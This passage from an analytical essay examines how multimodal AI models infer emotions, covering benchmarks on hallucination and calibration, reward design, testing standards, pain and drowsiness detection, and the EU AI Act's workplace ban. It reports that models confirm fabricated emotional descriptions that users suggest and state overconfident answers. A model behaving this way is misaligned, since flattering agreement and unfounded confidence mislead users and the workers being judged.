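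The method does little to catch inferences stated as fact. A conclusion passes if it fits the evidence and the reasoning before it, so if the worker smiles and sounds warm, "she is happy" would count as supported, just as "she looks happy" would. The rate therefore measures how often models contradict or embellish a recording, but not how often they treat an expression as a feeling.

Zeng and colleagues also built a remedy, HMER, which needs no further training. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time, and the evaluator checks each sentence. If the evaluator finds an unsupported claim, HMER lowers the probability of the words the model favoured at that point, and the model rewrites the sentence. HMER also suppresses likely substitutes, because suppressing only "aggressive" might just produce "hostile". After up to three retries, HMER keeps the version with the lowest rate of unsupported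 claims, and the model continues from there.

HMER cut the rate from 32.4 to 23.5 per cent for AffectGPT, from 41.3 to 31.5 for R1-Omni and from 16.1 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The same evaluator chose the sentences and graded the result, so some of that gain came from the test's design. The models also named emotions slightly better, which is more independent evidence of improvement. AffectGPT's F1, for example, rose from 52.2 to 55.2. With three retries allowed, HMER took an average of 157 seconds to produce an answer, which is too slow for live conversation.

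### Accepting true and false descriptions alike

Users often put a description into the question ("Is she annoyed here?"), and a model that tends to agree will confirm it. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,742 yes-or-no questions, some about textbook knowledge of emotion and the rest about the emotional content of texts, images, speech and videos. The questions come in pairs, one with a true description and one with a fabricated description, and a model scores only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, and always answering yes would score zero.

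Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45 per cent overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 19 and Emotion-LLaMA 15, both worse than guessing. On the questions about texts, images and recordings, without the textbook knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 33 per cent. The separate results for true and fabricated descriptions explain how a model can do worse than chance:

- Emotion-LLaMA accepted 77 per cent of the true descriptions and 78 per cent of the fabricated ones, so its "yes" carried no information at all.
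- Qwen2.5-Omni erred in the other direction, accepting only 36 per cent of the true descriptions and 28 per cent of the fabricated ones.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 62 per cent and 38 per cent, which is enough to shift the odds but far too little to settle a dispute about a colleague's mood.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may discriminate better. Xing and colleagues improved the results with a prompt that made a model list the relevant cues, answer, explain its answer and then answer again. On the perception questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Emotion-LLaMA rose from 10 to 26 per cent, which only brought it up to the level of guessing.

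### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A yes-or-no test can't show whether a model gives a sensible degree of confidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, measured this on VECBench, a benchmark that they assembled from six sets of images labelled with emotions. Models named an emotion for each image and then said how confident they were. To score them, Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

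error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the band's share of correct answers and its average stated confidence. If a model gives a confidence of 90 per cent for each of 100 images and gets 45 of them right, its error is 45 points. The table gives results on images from the same sources as EmoCaliber's training data. For one kind of question, models chose among 7 to 25 emotions; for the other, they classified the emotion as positive or negative.

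| Model | Accuracy, many emotions | Calibration error | Accuracy, positive or negative | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.7% | 49.2 | 77.2% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.0% | 49.0 | 81.5% | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 28.2 | 81.2% | 3.4 |
| EmoCaliber | 55.0% | 13.6 | 82.0% | 4.8 |

If the whole gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence, then on questions about specific emotions, such as awe or contentment, Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence was about 90 per cent and its accuracy 41 per cent, while GPT-5's average confidence was about 71 per cent and its accuracy 43 per cent. On the easier question of whether a picture was pleasant, GPT-5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. A user who learned to trust its confidence on the easier question would be misled by the same confidence score on the harder one.

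EmoCaliber, which Wu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL to state its confidence accurately, had the smallest error on the harder question. But it was hardly better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, EmoCaliber gave the right one higher confidence about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for GPT-5. Training mostly lowered the model's confidence to a realistic level, which would stop users from overrating its answers in general but help them less in deciding which ones to ignore.

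Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. VECBench labels images with the emotions they evoke in viewers, so a well-calibrated "60 per cent awe" describes viewers' reactions, not the feelings of a person in the picture. Likewise, a speech model calibrated against listeners' ratings would be badly overconfident about speakers' own activation, which the listeners to MuSE's monologues could not judge.

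### Questions that a recording can't settle

Sometimes a model should have low confidence in every available answer. Annotators disagree about the emotion in many lines from *Friends* and other scripted dialogue. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) argues that it is unfair to mark a model down on such lines for missing the single official label, and counts an answer as correct if it matches any annotator's label. The eight language models it tested tended to choose the same emotion, with agreement reaching 69 per cent on MELD's lines from *Friends* and 59 per cent on IEMOCAP. Someone who gets the same answer from several models may therefore conclude that the emotion is clear when people would disagree about it.

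The more lenient scoring is fair to models that pick one of several reasonable readings, but a response such as "people would disagree about this line" still gets no credit because it matches none of the labels.

Research on abstention, meaning declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient, has mostly dealt with factual questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) made answerable questions about images and text unanswerable and found that three leading models rarely abstained with ordinary prompts. They did abstain when the image or text was missing, but they tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence. This is a bad sign for emotion recognition, where contradictory evidence, such as a smile with a flat voice, is much more common than a missing face.

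*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) measured how often people and models declined to answer questions about a recording as more of its inputs conflicted. When none of the inputs was reliable, people declined about 98 per cent of the questions, and no model declined more than 82 per cent. Two models, VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4, declined between 13 and 23 per cent. Other models also declined when one input was still reliable and people could nearly always find the answer. Asking the models to reason step by step helped eight of the ten. These results probably overstate how well models would handle questions about emotion, since a better recording would reveal the answer to a factual question, whereas even a perfect recording might not show whether the worker hates her job.

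### What training rewards

These habits have a plausible source in the way developers train emotion models. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *OneEmo*, trained a small model on eight emotion tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the tasks that involve recognising emotions, the score is

reward = 0.5 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 1.0 × answer

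The format mark is 1 if the answer has the required layout. A language model grades whether the reasoning is consistent with a list of visible facts and leads to the final answer. When the emotion comes from a fixed list, the answer mark is 1 if the emotion matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The grader is told to penalise invented observations, which should reduce one kind of overclaim. But the model can still infer what someone feels from how they look, as long as the inference doesn't conflict with the listed facts. A smile is consistent with both "she is happy" and "she is putting on a brave face", so either inference could earn full marks. The grader can take marks off for "weakly grounded" inferences, but it isn't told to prefer "looks happy" to "is happy".

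The reward favors guessing over abstaining, however small the chance of being right. A model that reasoned perfectly and concluded that the clip was inconclusive would receive 0.5 for format, 0.3 for reasoning and nothing for the answer, a total of 0.8. If it guessed instead, with equally good reasoning and one chance in five of matching the label, it would average 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 1.0. The reward suits a benchmark scored on labels, and OneEmo's average score across the recognition and understanding tasks rose from 55.0 to 71.2, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.9.

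OneEmo's training examples encourage the same inference from cue to feeling. Another model was given the correct label for each example and wrote the reasoning to reach it. For basic emotions, it was instructed to follow Ekman's theory and deduce the label from facial and other behavioural markers. Psychology postgraduates repaired examples whose reasoning didn't lead to the label. A constructionist would say that this trains OneEmo on one side of an unresolved dispute as if it were established method.

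Better judges of reasoning wouldn't necessarily solve this. Some developers have a language model compare two explanations and reward the better one, but Han and colleagues point out that such a judge can't distinguish an explanation based on the recording from one that merely sounds plausible.

EmoCaliber's reward differs by scoring the model's stated confidence, *c*, as well as its label. The confidence score is log(*c*) when the answer is right and log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong, so its average is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time averages about −1.23 if it states 95 per cent confidence and −0.67 if it states 60. Most of the improvement in calibration came earlier, when Wu and colleagues trained the model on examples that already included suitable confidence figures. That step cut the calibration error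 from 49.2 to 14.7, and the reward then cut it to 13.6.

Developers can reward abstention in a similar way. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *w* points and "I can't tell" earns nothing. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains by answering only if

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90 per cent, which might suit a system whose output goes into a worker's personnel file.

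The closest test of such training did not involve emotion. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model written analyses whose causal claims rested on faulty evidence. The prompts told the model to act on the claims and did not invite criticism. Before training, it refused 25 per cent of the time. After training on examples and then on a reward for correct refusals, it refused all 40 faulty claims, usually naming the flaw, and only 1.1 per cent of 281 sound ones. A comparison model trained on the same material, but with claims and answers mismatched, refused 5 per cent of the faulty claims and 91 per cent of the sound ones. Training on the examples alone also led the model to refuse every faulty claim, so the experiment can't show that the reward added anything.

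Yin's study is a single-author draft that covers only text, and models rather than people judged the refusals. It still suggests that a model can learn to hold back without becoming useless. But the training needs labels showing which claims go beyond their evidence, and emotion datasets rarely include them. If observers' votes were treated as the correct answers, "happy" would be correct for every call in which the worker smiles, however she felt, so the model would never be penalized for an unsupported claim about her feelings. Training a model to hold back about feelings would require self-reports, or examples that people had marked as undecidable.

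### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on that model's safety testing, distinguished conclusions about a speaker that the audio alone could support from those it could not, a distinction that would also help in emotion recognition. It called the unsupported kind "ungrounded inference", with examples such as race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality and intelligence. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for these inferences and to hedge its answers about traits the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." The share of test requests that the model handled correctly rose from 60 to 84 per cent.

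Neither list of examples mentions emotion, although outside testers explored emotional perception. By the card's definitions, the category should depend on the claim. Audio alone can't establish what a speaker feels, so a question about her feelings belongs with intelligence and personality. A question about how she sounds to a listener belongs with accent, and the hedged wording suits it, as in "Based on the audio, she sounds calm." A developer who applied the rule this way would let a model describe perceived emotion but not present it as a fact about what the speaker feels.

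Microsoft took a blunter approach in 2022 and removed emotion inference from its face service. This prevents every kind of overclaim in that product, but it also rules out defensible descriptions. It has no effect on a general-purpose model that will infer emotion from an uploaded clip.

### The cost of hedging

Many people would find a model that followed all this advice exhausting. A user who asks whether a friend looks upset in a photograph wants "yes, a bit", and someone who gets a paragraph on the limits of facial evidence will stop asking. People also often say "she's happy" without claiming to know what she feels, and listeners take it to mean that she seems happy. On this view, the bare statement isn't an overclaim. Refusing too much also makes a model less useful. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o still correctly handled only 83 per cent of the permissible requests to identify a speaker,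 such as attributing a famous quotation.

This pressure affects what developers count as a fault. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, AffectGPT inferred pride or confidence from a clip with the subtitle "Years have passed without any setbacks for Yan Fei." After HMER, it described a neutral face and a calm voice and added that it couldn't determine the specific emotion without more context. Zeng and colleagues present this as excessive caution, a limitation of their method, but it seems the better answer for a neutral face and one ambiguous sentence.

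The same example suggests that hedging alone doesn't make an answer honest. AffectGPT's original answer was full of hedges: the sentence "may" describe a career and "may" carry a tone of pride. But it still treated a trembling voice and slow, cautious speech as signs of confidence. Users can't tell which claims to doubt when every claim has a "may" attached.

Most of the better wordings take nothing away from the user. Leaving out an invented cue shortens an answer, "she looks happy" is as short as "she is happy", and "probably" adds one word. Only abstaining gives the user less, and it is needed only when a user asks for more than the recording contains. Even then, the answer can follow "I can't tell" with a description of what the recording does contain, or with a question the user could ask the friend.

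The appeal to convention works in a conversation where the listener knows that the speaker is guessing from a photograph. It fails when the answer is passed on without that context. Software at a call centre may copy the model's "happy" into a spreadsheet under the heading "emotion", and a manager who opens the file three months later sees only a word beside a worker's name. A heading such as "how she came across to listeners" would make clear that each entry records an impression.

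## How to test each kind of claim

If a call centre records how a worker came across to listeners, anyone can check the record by playing the calls to listeners. Other claims about the worker need different tests. The table lists each claim with its criterion, meaning the evidence that decides whether the claim is right, and a suitable test.

| Claim | Criterion | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The corners of her lips rose (movement) | Action units scored by trained coders | Compare the software with several coders on ordinary footage, and report how well the coders agree |
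| Viewers would call her happy (perceived emotion) | The spread of answers from a named group of observers | Show each clip to about 20 people from that group and compare the model's probabilities with their votes |
| She means to come across as happy (expressed emotion) | Her statement of what she was trying to convey | Ask her straight after the call, separately from what she felt |
| She feels happy (felt emotion) | Her private report at that moment, with a note of the situation | Prompt her at random times over several weeks and compare her with herself |
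| She is burnt out (condition) | A clinical assessment | Have clinicians assess her without seeing the model's output |
| She will resign (prediction) | What she later does | Record the prediction, then wait |

Workers report both their intentions and their feelings, so testers need to ask about each separately. *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* gives an idea of how much the choice of question matters.

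In a 2025 study, researchers asked people both what emotion they perceived and what they felt, then trained a model to predict the two answers from eye movements, personality and the emotion in the material shown. The model's best F1 score was 0.77 for perceived valence and 0.58 for felt valence. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025) describes a dataset that other researchers can use in the same way. The dataset's 73 participants watched 84 clips of actors and answered both questions after each one.

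Testers can use the note of the situation to check whether a model's output depends on the worker or only on the customer's behaviour. Mauss and colleagues recommend comparing each person with themselves over time. They report that studies comparing different people have found links between feeling and behaviour ranging from slightly negative to strongly positive.

Clinical assessments can be wrong too. *Speech analysis in psychiatric disorders* (Anmella, 2025) describes a project that compares the speech of people with bipolar disorder against clinical rating scales. But *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* points out that clinicians fill in such scales after an interview and bring their own biases. A careful tester would have two clinicians assess some of the same people independently.

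### Five requirements

Even with the right criterion, a developer can choose easy recordings or report a flattering number. Five requirements make that harder.

The people and settings in a test should resemble those of the intended use. For a call centre, that means real calls by working staff, with bad lines and background noise. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, has a similar requirement for pain-assessment software. Its October 2025 order allowing an app called PainChek onto the market requires makers of such software to test it on the intended patients, under the expected conditions of use, against a relevant clinical standard (FDA, 2025).

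Each emotion should also be as common in the test as it is in use. Testers can do this by sampling moments at random instead of picking clips in which something happens. For a rare emotion, they should report precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of moments with that emotion that the system finds).

Overall figures can hide failures, so testers should report results by culture, disability and type of voice. If 3 per cent of workers have hoarse voices and a system misjudges all of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most 3 points. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the workforce and 5 per cent of moments are angry, 1,000 reports will include only two or three angry ones from that group. Testers should therefore recruit extra people from small groups and give each a smaller weight in the overall figures. The FDA's order requires labels to name any groups for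 whom the software may work less well or for whom the maker has not validated it.

A model's stated confidence should match how often it is right by the criterion for that claim, and the model should be able to answer "I can't tell". Testers have to report how often it gives that answer, because a developer could otherwise reach high precision by letting the model answer only the ten easiest clips in a thousand. They should also check which speakers get that answer, because a system that abstained on every speaker with a strong accent could look accurate while being useless to those speakers.

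Finally, the system must beat simple baselines. One is to predict the emotion from a transcript alone. Another is to assume the person feels as they usually do, since someone who is generally content will probably be content on a given afternoon. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell what the camera and microphone contribute.

### A thousand reports

In an invented example, call-centre workers privately report their feelings at 1,000 random moments and are angry in 50 of them. A full system analyses face, voice and words, while a baseline uses only the transcript.

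| | Full system | Words only | Always "not angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments flagged as angry | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Flags that are right | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| False alarms | 65 | 56 | 0 |
| Precision | 19% | 20% | – |
| Recall | 30% | 28% | 0% |
| Accuracy over all moments | 90.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |

The seller could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, although a program that never detected anger would be 95 per cent accurate. With the face and voice added, the seller's system detected one more angry moment but raised nine more false alarms, so the face and voice contributed almost nothing.

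A balanced test would hide this, because with 500 angry moments and 500 others the same system's precision would be about 81 per cent.

Fifty angry moments are too few to show whether adding face and voice improves recall slightly. The margin of error on the full system's recall is about plus or minus 13 points. Comparing both systems on the same moments reduces the uncertainty, but a seller would still need a much larger test to prove a two-point gain.

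### Feelings in daily life

Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for speech in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, using 12,285 phone recordings by 934 students in Texas. Up to three times a day for three weeks, the students rated how content, sad and energetic they felt, then recorded a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers tested their models on students whose data they had not used in training, and measured how well the predictions matched the order of the students' own ratings.

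| Input | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Words only | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness, rhythm and similar measures | 0.15 | none usable | 0.11 |

Adding the voice to the words raised scores by 0.01 to 0.03. A neural network that worked directly from the sound scored nearly as well as the text model, but Koch and colleagues think it probably picked up some of the words too. Blanking out emotion words lowered the text model's scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the predictions didn't depend only on students saying things like "I'm happy".

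The design favours words over tone of voice, because the researchers asked students to talk about their feelings, which few people do on a call about a bill. Microphones also vary between phones, which may have made tone of voice harder to measure. The test shows how well a model ranks recordings by strangers, but it doesn't establish whether the model could track changes in one person's feelings.

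Tracking how one person's feelings change is harder. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, models of adolescents' texts explained between 11 and 38 per cent of the variation in negative emotions across the whole group, but did much worse when scored on each adolescent separately. A model can score well across a group by learning who tends to be unhappy.

Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, compared predictions based on people's past ratings with predictions based on their phone data. The 133 participants rated their feelings five times a day for two weeks while an app logged their location, calls and screen use. The baseline used each person's average rating from the earlier days as the prediction. On the final day or so, it explained 40 per cent of the variation in negative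 feelings and 36 per cent in positive ones. Models that used the phone data without identifying the person explained 5 and 11 per cent, respectively.

The fullest model, which combined phone data with each person's past reports, raised the figure for negative feelings to 45 per cent and cut the average error from 0.66 to 0.62 on a seven-point scale. It brought no reliable gain for positive feelings. The small improvement for negative feelings is probably an overestimate, because Zhu and colleagues tried twelve versions and reported the one with the lowest error on the test data.

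Other studies of models fitted to one person show the same pattern. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, personal models beat general ones, but predicting each person's average did about as well as the best model. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* found that personal models had the smallest errors, but some of their predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. *Camera-based implicit mind reading by capturing higher-order semantic dynamics of human gaze* (2025) reports scores of 73.4 to 74.7 per cent for models fitted to each of ten users, against 72.2 for one general model. A product advertised as "personalised" emotion recognition may mostly measure each customer's temperament and reveal little about how she feels during a particular call.

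Averages over many people are easier to get right. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025) found that smile intensity in more than 400,000 video snippets from everyday phone use varied over the day and week much as well-being does in surveys. This supports using smiles to study populations, but it doesn't test whether one smiling person is happy.

### Pain and fatigue

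Pain, which the International Association for the Study of Pain defines as both a sensory and an emotional experience, raises the same problem as emotion because only the patient feels it. Researchers can at least cause pain in known amounts. The review *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* reports that software from 2022 distinguished the faces of people feeling no pain from those feeling the strongest heat pain with 73.2 per cent accuracy. The software had not seen those people before, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

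*Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) compared software's pain scores with patients' own ratings. The software analysed the faces of 50 people in a recovery room after surgery, using the first few seconds to learn each person's resting face, and scored their pain five times over half an hour. Its scores correlated 0.74 with the patients' ratings, twice the best figure for students' speech, but it recognised only 44 per cent of severe pain cases.

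Pain also fell over the half hour, so a score that simply dropped with time would have produced part of that correlation. A baseline that used only the minutes since arrival would show how much of it. The study excluded patients who needed opioids during that time, who were probably among those in the most pain. The system is meant to help patients who can't communicate, but all participants had to be fully alert and free of facial paralysis.

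PainChek's makers tested their app on the people it is meant for, but couldn't use self-reports. The app scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine signs of pain. A carer then answers yes-or-no questions about 33 other signs, such as sounds and movements. Each sign counts for one point, and "moderate" pain starts at 12 points, so facial signs alone can't give a score above "mild".

Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, studied 103 nursing home residents with dementia. One rater used the PainChek app, which is already on sale, while another independently filled in the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on observation. The app agreed with the scale in 92.7 per cent of cases with no pain, 69.1 per cent of mild, 75 per cent of moderate and 83.3 per cent of severe cases. However, the scale confirmed only 38.3 per cent of the app's "severe" results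 (its predictive value for severe pain). Mak and colleagues, two of whom work for PainChek, attribute this to the small number of severe cases. This is the same effect of rarity as in the thousand reports.

According to PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, repeating the assessment gave the same category 66.7 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent for severe pain. The Abbey scale was even less consistent, so it may account for some of the disagreements between the two. The study excluded people whose faces can't move normally, so its results don't apply to them.

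These figures support a claim about how much pain a resident appears to be in, because the criterion was an observer's judgement. Another observer scale might have given a different answer. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025), 14 per cent of PainChek ratings of resting patients were above "no pain", while a different scale indicated pain in 40 per cent of the patients. In *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026), the share of 156 residents with evidence of pain ranged from 13 per cent by verbal report to 27 per cent by observers' assessment.

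The official test for drowsiness warnings in cars sets a much lower standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires new cars to warn sleepy drivers, typically by analysing steering and lane position. The system must work without facial recognition or other biometric data. To validate it, the carmaker has at least ten people drive and rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a nine-level scale. The system can pass by detecting, on average, more than 40 per cent of the episodes in which drivers become sleepy enough to need a warning. Carmakers may use brain recordings, eyelid closure or sleep experts' ratings of video instead of self-ratings if they can show that the measure is equivalent.

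The rule tells makers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms, so the pass mark alone doesn't penalise a system that warns too often. That may be tolerable when a false alarm only briefly annoys the driver, but it would not be if the alarm went to her employer. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that self-rated sleepiness is the wrong thing to test against. Optalert has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but sleepy people may well misjudge how sleepy they are. Regulators have kept using self-ratings so far. In March 2026 WP.29 (2026), the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted a proposal for a regulation based on the European one.

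### Cost and privacy

Collecting repeated reports costs less than companies might expect. Zhu and colleagues recruited 179 people, paid each up to $150 and received 8,690 reports, or about $3 a report before staff and equipment. If 5% of reports described anger, a test with 500 angry moments would need 10,000 reports and about $30,000 in payments. Personal models would cost more, because each new user would have to supply data. In *Capturing naturalistic thoughts using a precision experience sampling idiographic approach*, a study of thoughts and not emotions, predictions for individuals worked much better for a group whose members had each given many reports.

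Money doesn't solve the problem of missing data. People skipped 31 per cent of Zhu's surveys, and the researchers dropped 46 participants who had answered too few. People who are furious or overwhelmed may be the least likely to fill in a form, so the data could lack the emotions that matter most to a buyer. Koch and colleagues discarded 3,311 recordings in which software detected more than one speaker, which a call centre couldn't do because every call has two.

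Privacy is a bigger problem than cost. A worker who reports her anger several times a day reveals more about her feelings than the software is likely to infer, and if her employer can see the answers, she has good reason to lie. An outside body would have to collect them, and customers on the recordings would also need to consent. Koch and colleagues suggest analysing speech on the phone itself, so that recordings need not leave it. Asking for consent can also make behaviour less natural. The smartphone study of smiles captured unguarded faces partly because participants did not know that researchers would analyse their expressions.

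It is still unreasonable to skip the test, because a few hundred paid volunteers can refuse the intrusion or stop, while workers whose employer installs an untested system may be unable to do either.

### Whether felt emotion has a criterion at all

Some critics, including Patterson and colleagues, would leave the felt-emotion row of the table empty. If constructionists are right that no central mechanism produces an emotion, the worker may have no hidden state for a model to identify correctly or incorrectly.

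Clinicians have a similar problem with pain. No instrument can confirm a patient's report, but they treat self-report as the gold standard because it is the most direct evidence available and it changes as expected. For example, reported pain fell as Tarkhan's patients recovered. Reports of emotion can be trusted to some extent for the same reasons, if they change when circumstances do and agree with one another. In Zhu's study, the four questions about negative feelings had a within-person reliability of 0.64, and the four about positive feelings 0.69. At 0.64, even a model that measured feelings perfectly would correlate only about 0.8 (√0.64) with the reports, but current models are still far below that.

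The comparison with pain isn't perfect, because researchers can set the temperature of a heat pad but not the strength of an insult. A tester who accepts the objection can still restate the claim as "she would say she was angry if someone asked her in private". That claim can be tested under any of the theories. Constructionists in particular should find it natural, since they think a person's own concepts help make the emotion what it is.

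The restated claim no longer implies that software can identify a person's feelings better than she can, which sellers may want to suggest. When her report is the criterion, a model that contradicts it is wrong. To show that software detects anger a worker hasn't noticed, a seller would have to record the prediction in advance and check it against what she does next.

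## What the European and Californian bans cover

A company could pass all of these tests and still break the law by selling its software to a European employer for use on staff. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a ban that depends on where or why someone uses a system, not on how accurate it is. California's legislature passed a similar ban for employers in August 2026. Each law permits some inferences about workers that the other forbids.

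### The European rule

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it. If a call centre tracks its workers' anger, both the call centre and the company that sold it the software can be liable.

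The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to fine breaches since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum of 35 million euros or 7 per cent for the ban on sexualised deepfakes, which was added to Article 5 in December 2026.

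Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 44, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the Act's articles and are used to interpret them. They listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match the first three of Barrett and colleagues' criteria. They also cited the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't specify what kind of data an inference must come from. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban doesn't use that term. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission followed the definition and interpreted the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are "not legally binding", according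 to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. The Danish regulator, the digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes the same view as the Commission. Its one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, limits the ban to biometric data such as a voice or facial expression.

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The AI Act does not, so a voice counts even if the software uses it only to judge mood. Gait, eye movements, heartbeats and brain activity count too.

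### Where the line falls

The table pairs some of the Commission's examples.

| Setting | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Faces at work | Counting how often a news presenter smiles at the camera | Concluding from a frown that an employee is unhappy |
| Writing | Analysing the words of an article for tone | Inferring an employee's emotions from the way she types |
| Online exams | Tracking students' gaze to catch cheating | Using the same software to detect anxiety |
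| Call centres | Detecting customers' anger to help staff cope | Tracking workers' anger |
| Staff training | Emotion feedback that the personnel department never sees | The same feedback if it affects a promotion |
| Language learning | An emotion-reading app that someone chooses for herself | The same app when a school requires it |

Recital 18 excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. A supermarket could count its cashiers' smiles by camera and let a manager conclude that the cashier with the lowest count is unhappy. The manager, rather than the AI system, would then have inferred the emotion. A regulator could still object under the recital's broad wording, and the ban would be easy to evade if it didn't cover such cases.

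The Commission warns companies against trying to avoid the ban by referring to attitudes, and it counts a finding that someone is showing an angry attitude as an inference about emotion. A developer who follows the advice to write "looks happy" instead of "is happy" makes a more honest product, because the wording claims less, but using it to monitor staff is probably still unlawful.

Commentators disagree about whether the ban also covers software that infers intentions, such as a worker's plan to resign. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, though the drafters could have written "emotions or intentions", as they did in the definition in Article 3(39). Recital 44 mentions intentions when describing the risks, but calls for a ban on systems that detect people's "emotional state". The Commission nevertheless includes intentions, for consistency with the definition.

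The ban's wording is better read as not covering a system that infers only intentions. A court would have good reason to read it that way, because companies that face such large fines should be able to tell from the law itself what it forbids. Reading Article 5(1)(f) just as literally could extend the ban to written text, since the article doesn't mention biometric data either, but recital 44 ties the risks to inferences from biometric data.

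The dispute affects few systems in practice. Software often infers an intention by first inferring an emotion, as in the Commission's example of a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent. The ban covers that system under either interpretation. A system that inferred intentions without inferring emotions would still be high-risk under the Act, and a cautious employer will follow the Commission's interpretation.

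Because the ban excludes written text, call centres could easily get around it by using software to transcribe a worker's calls and infer her mood from the words alone. Koch and colleagues found that students' words predicted their feelings almost as well as their words and voices together, so an employer might lose little accuracy. A regulator could object that the software has to process the worker's voice to produce the transcript, but the Commission ties the ban to the data used for the inference, which here would be the words. The software would still be high-risk under the Act if the employer used it to evaluate workers' performance or behaviour.

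Recorded calls also contain the customer's voice. The Commission accepts that systems aimed at the public, such as cameras that look for aggression in a stadium, will sometimes capture staff as well, provided that the operator tries to avoid this and the staff aren't harmed. A call centre that measures only customers' anger seems to be in a similar position. But it could rank its workers by how many of their customers end the call angry. The ban wouldn't apply, because nobody would have inferred the workers' emotions, though the ranking could affect them as much as a score of their own anger would.

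The ban is harder to apply to general-purpose models. If a manager uploads a photograph of an employee to a multimodal model and asks how the employee feels, this use appears to break the ban, even though nobody built the model for that purpose, because the model analyses the employee's face and the manager is acting for the employer. Asking the same question about a friend would not break it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. It is less clear whether the ban covers a worker who privately asks the model if a colleague is annoyed with her.

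The model's developer has a stronger defence than the manager because it didn't sell the model as a tool for reading employees' emotions. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that a system's ability to infer emotions may matter when a company puts it on the market. The Commission also expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in their terms. If the model answered "He is smiling, but I can't tell how he feels", its answer would be lawful and consistent with the evidence.

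### Medical and safety exceptions

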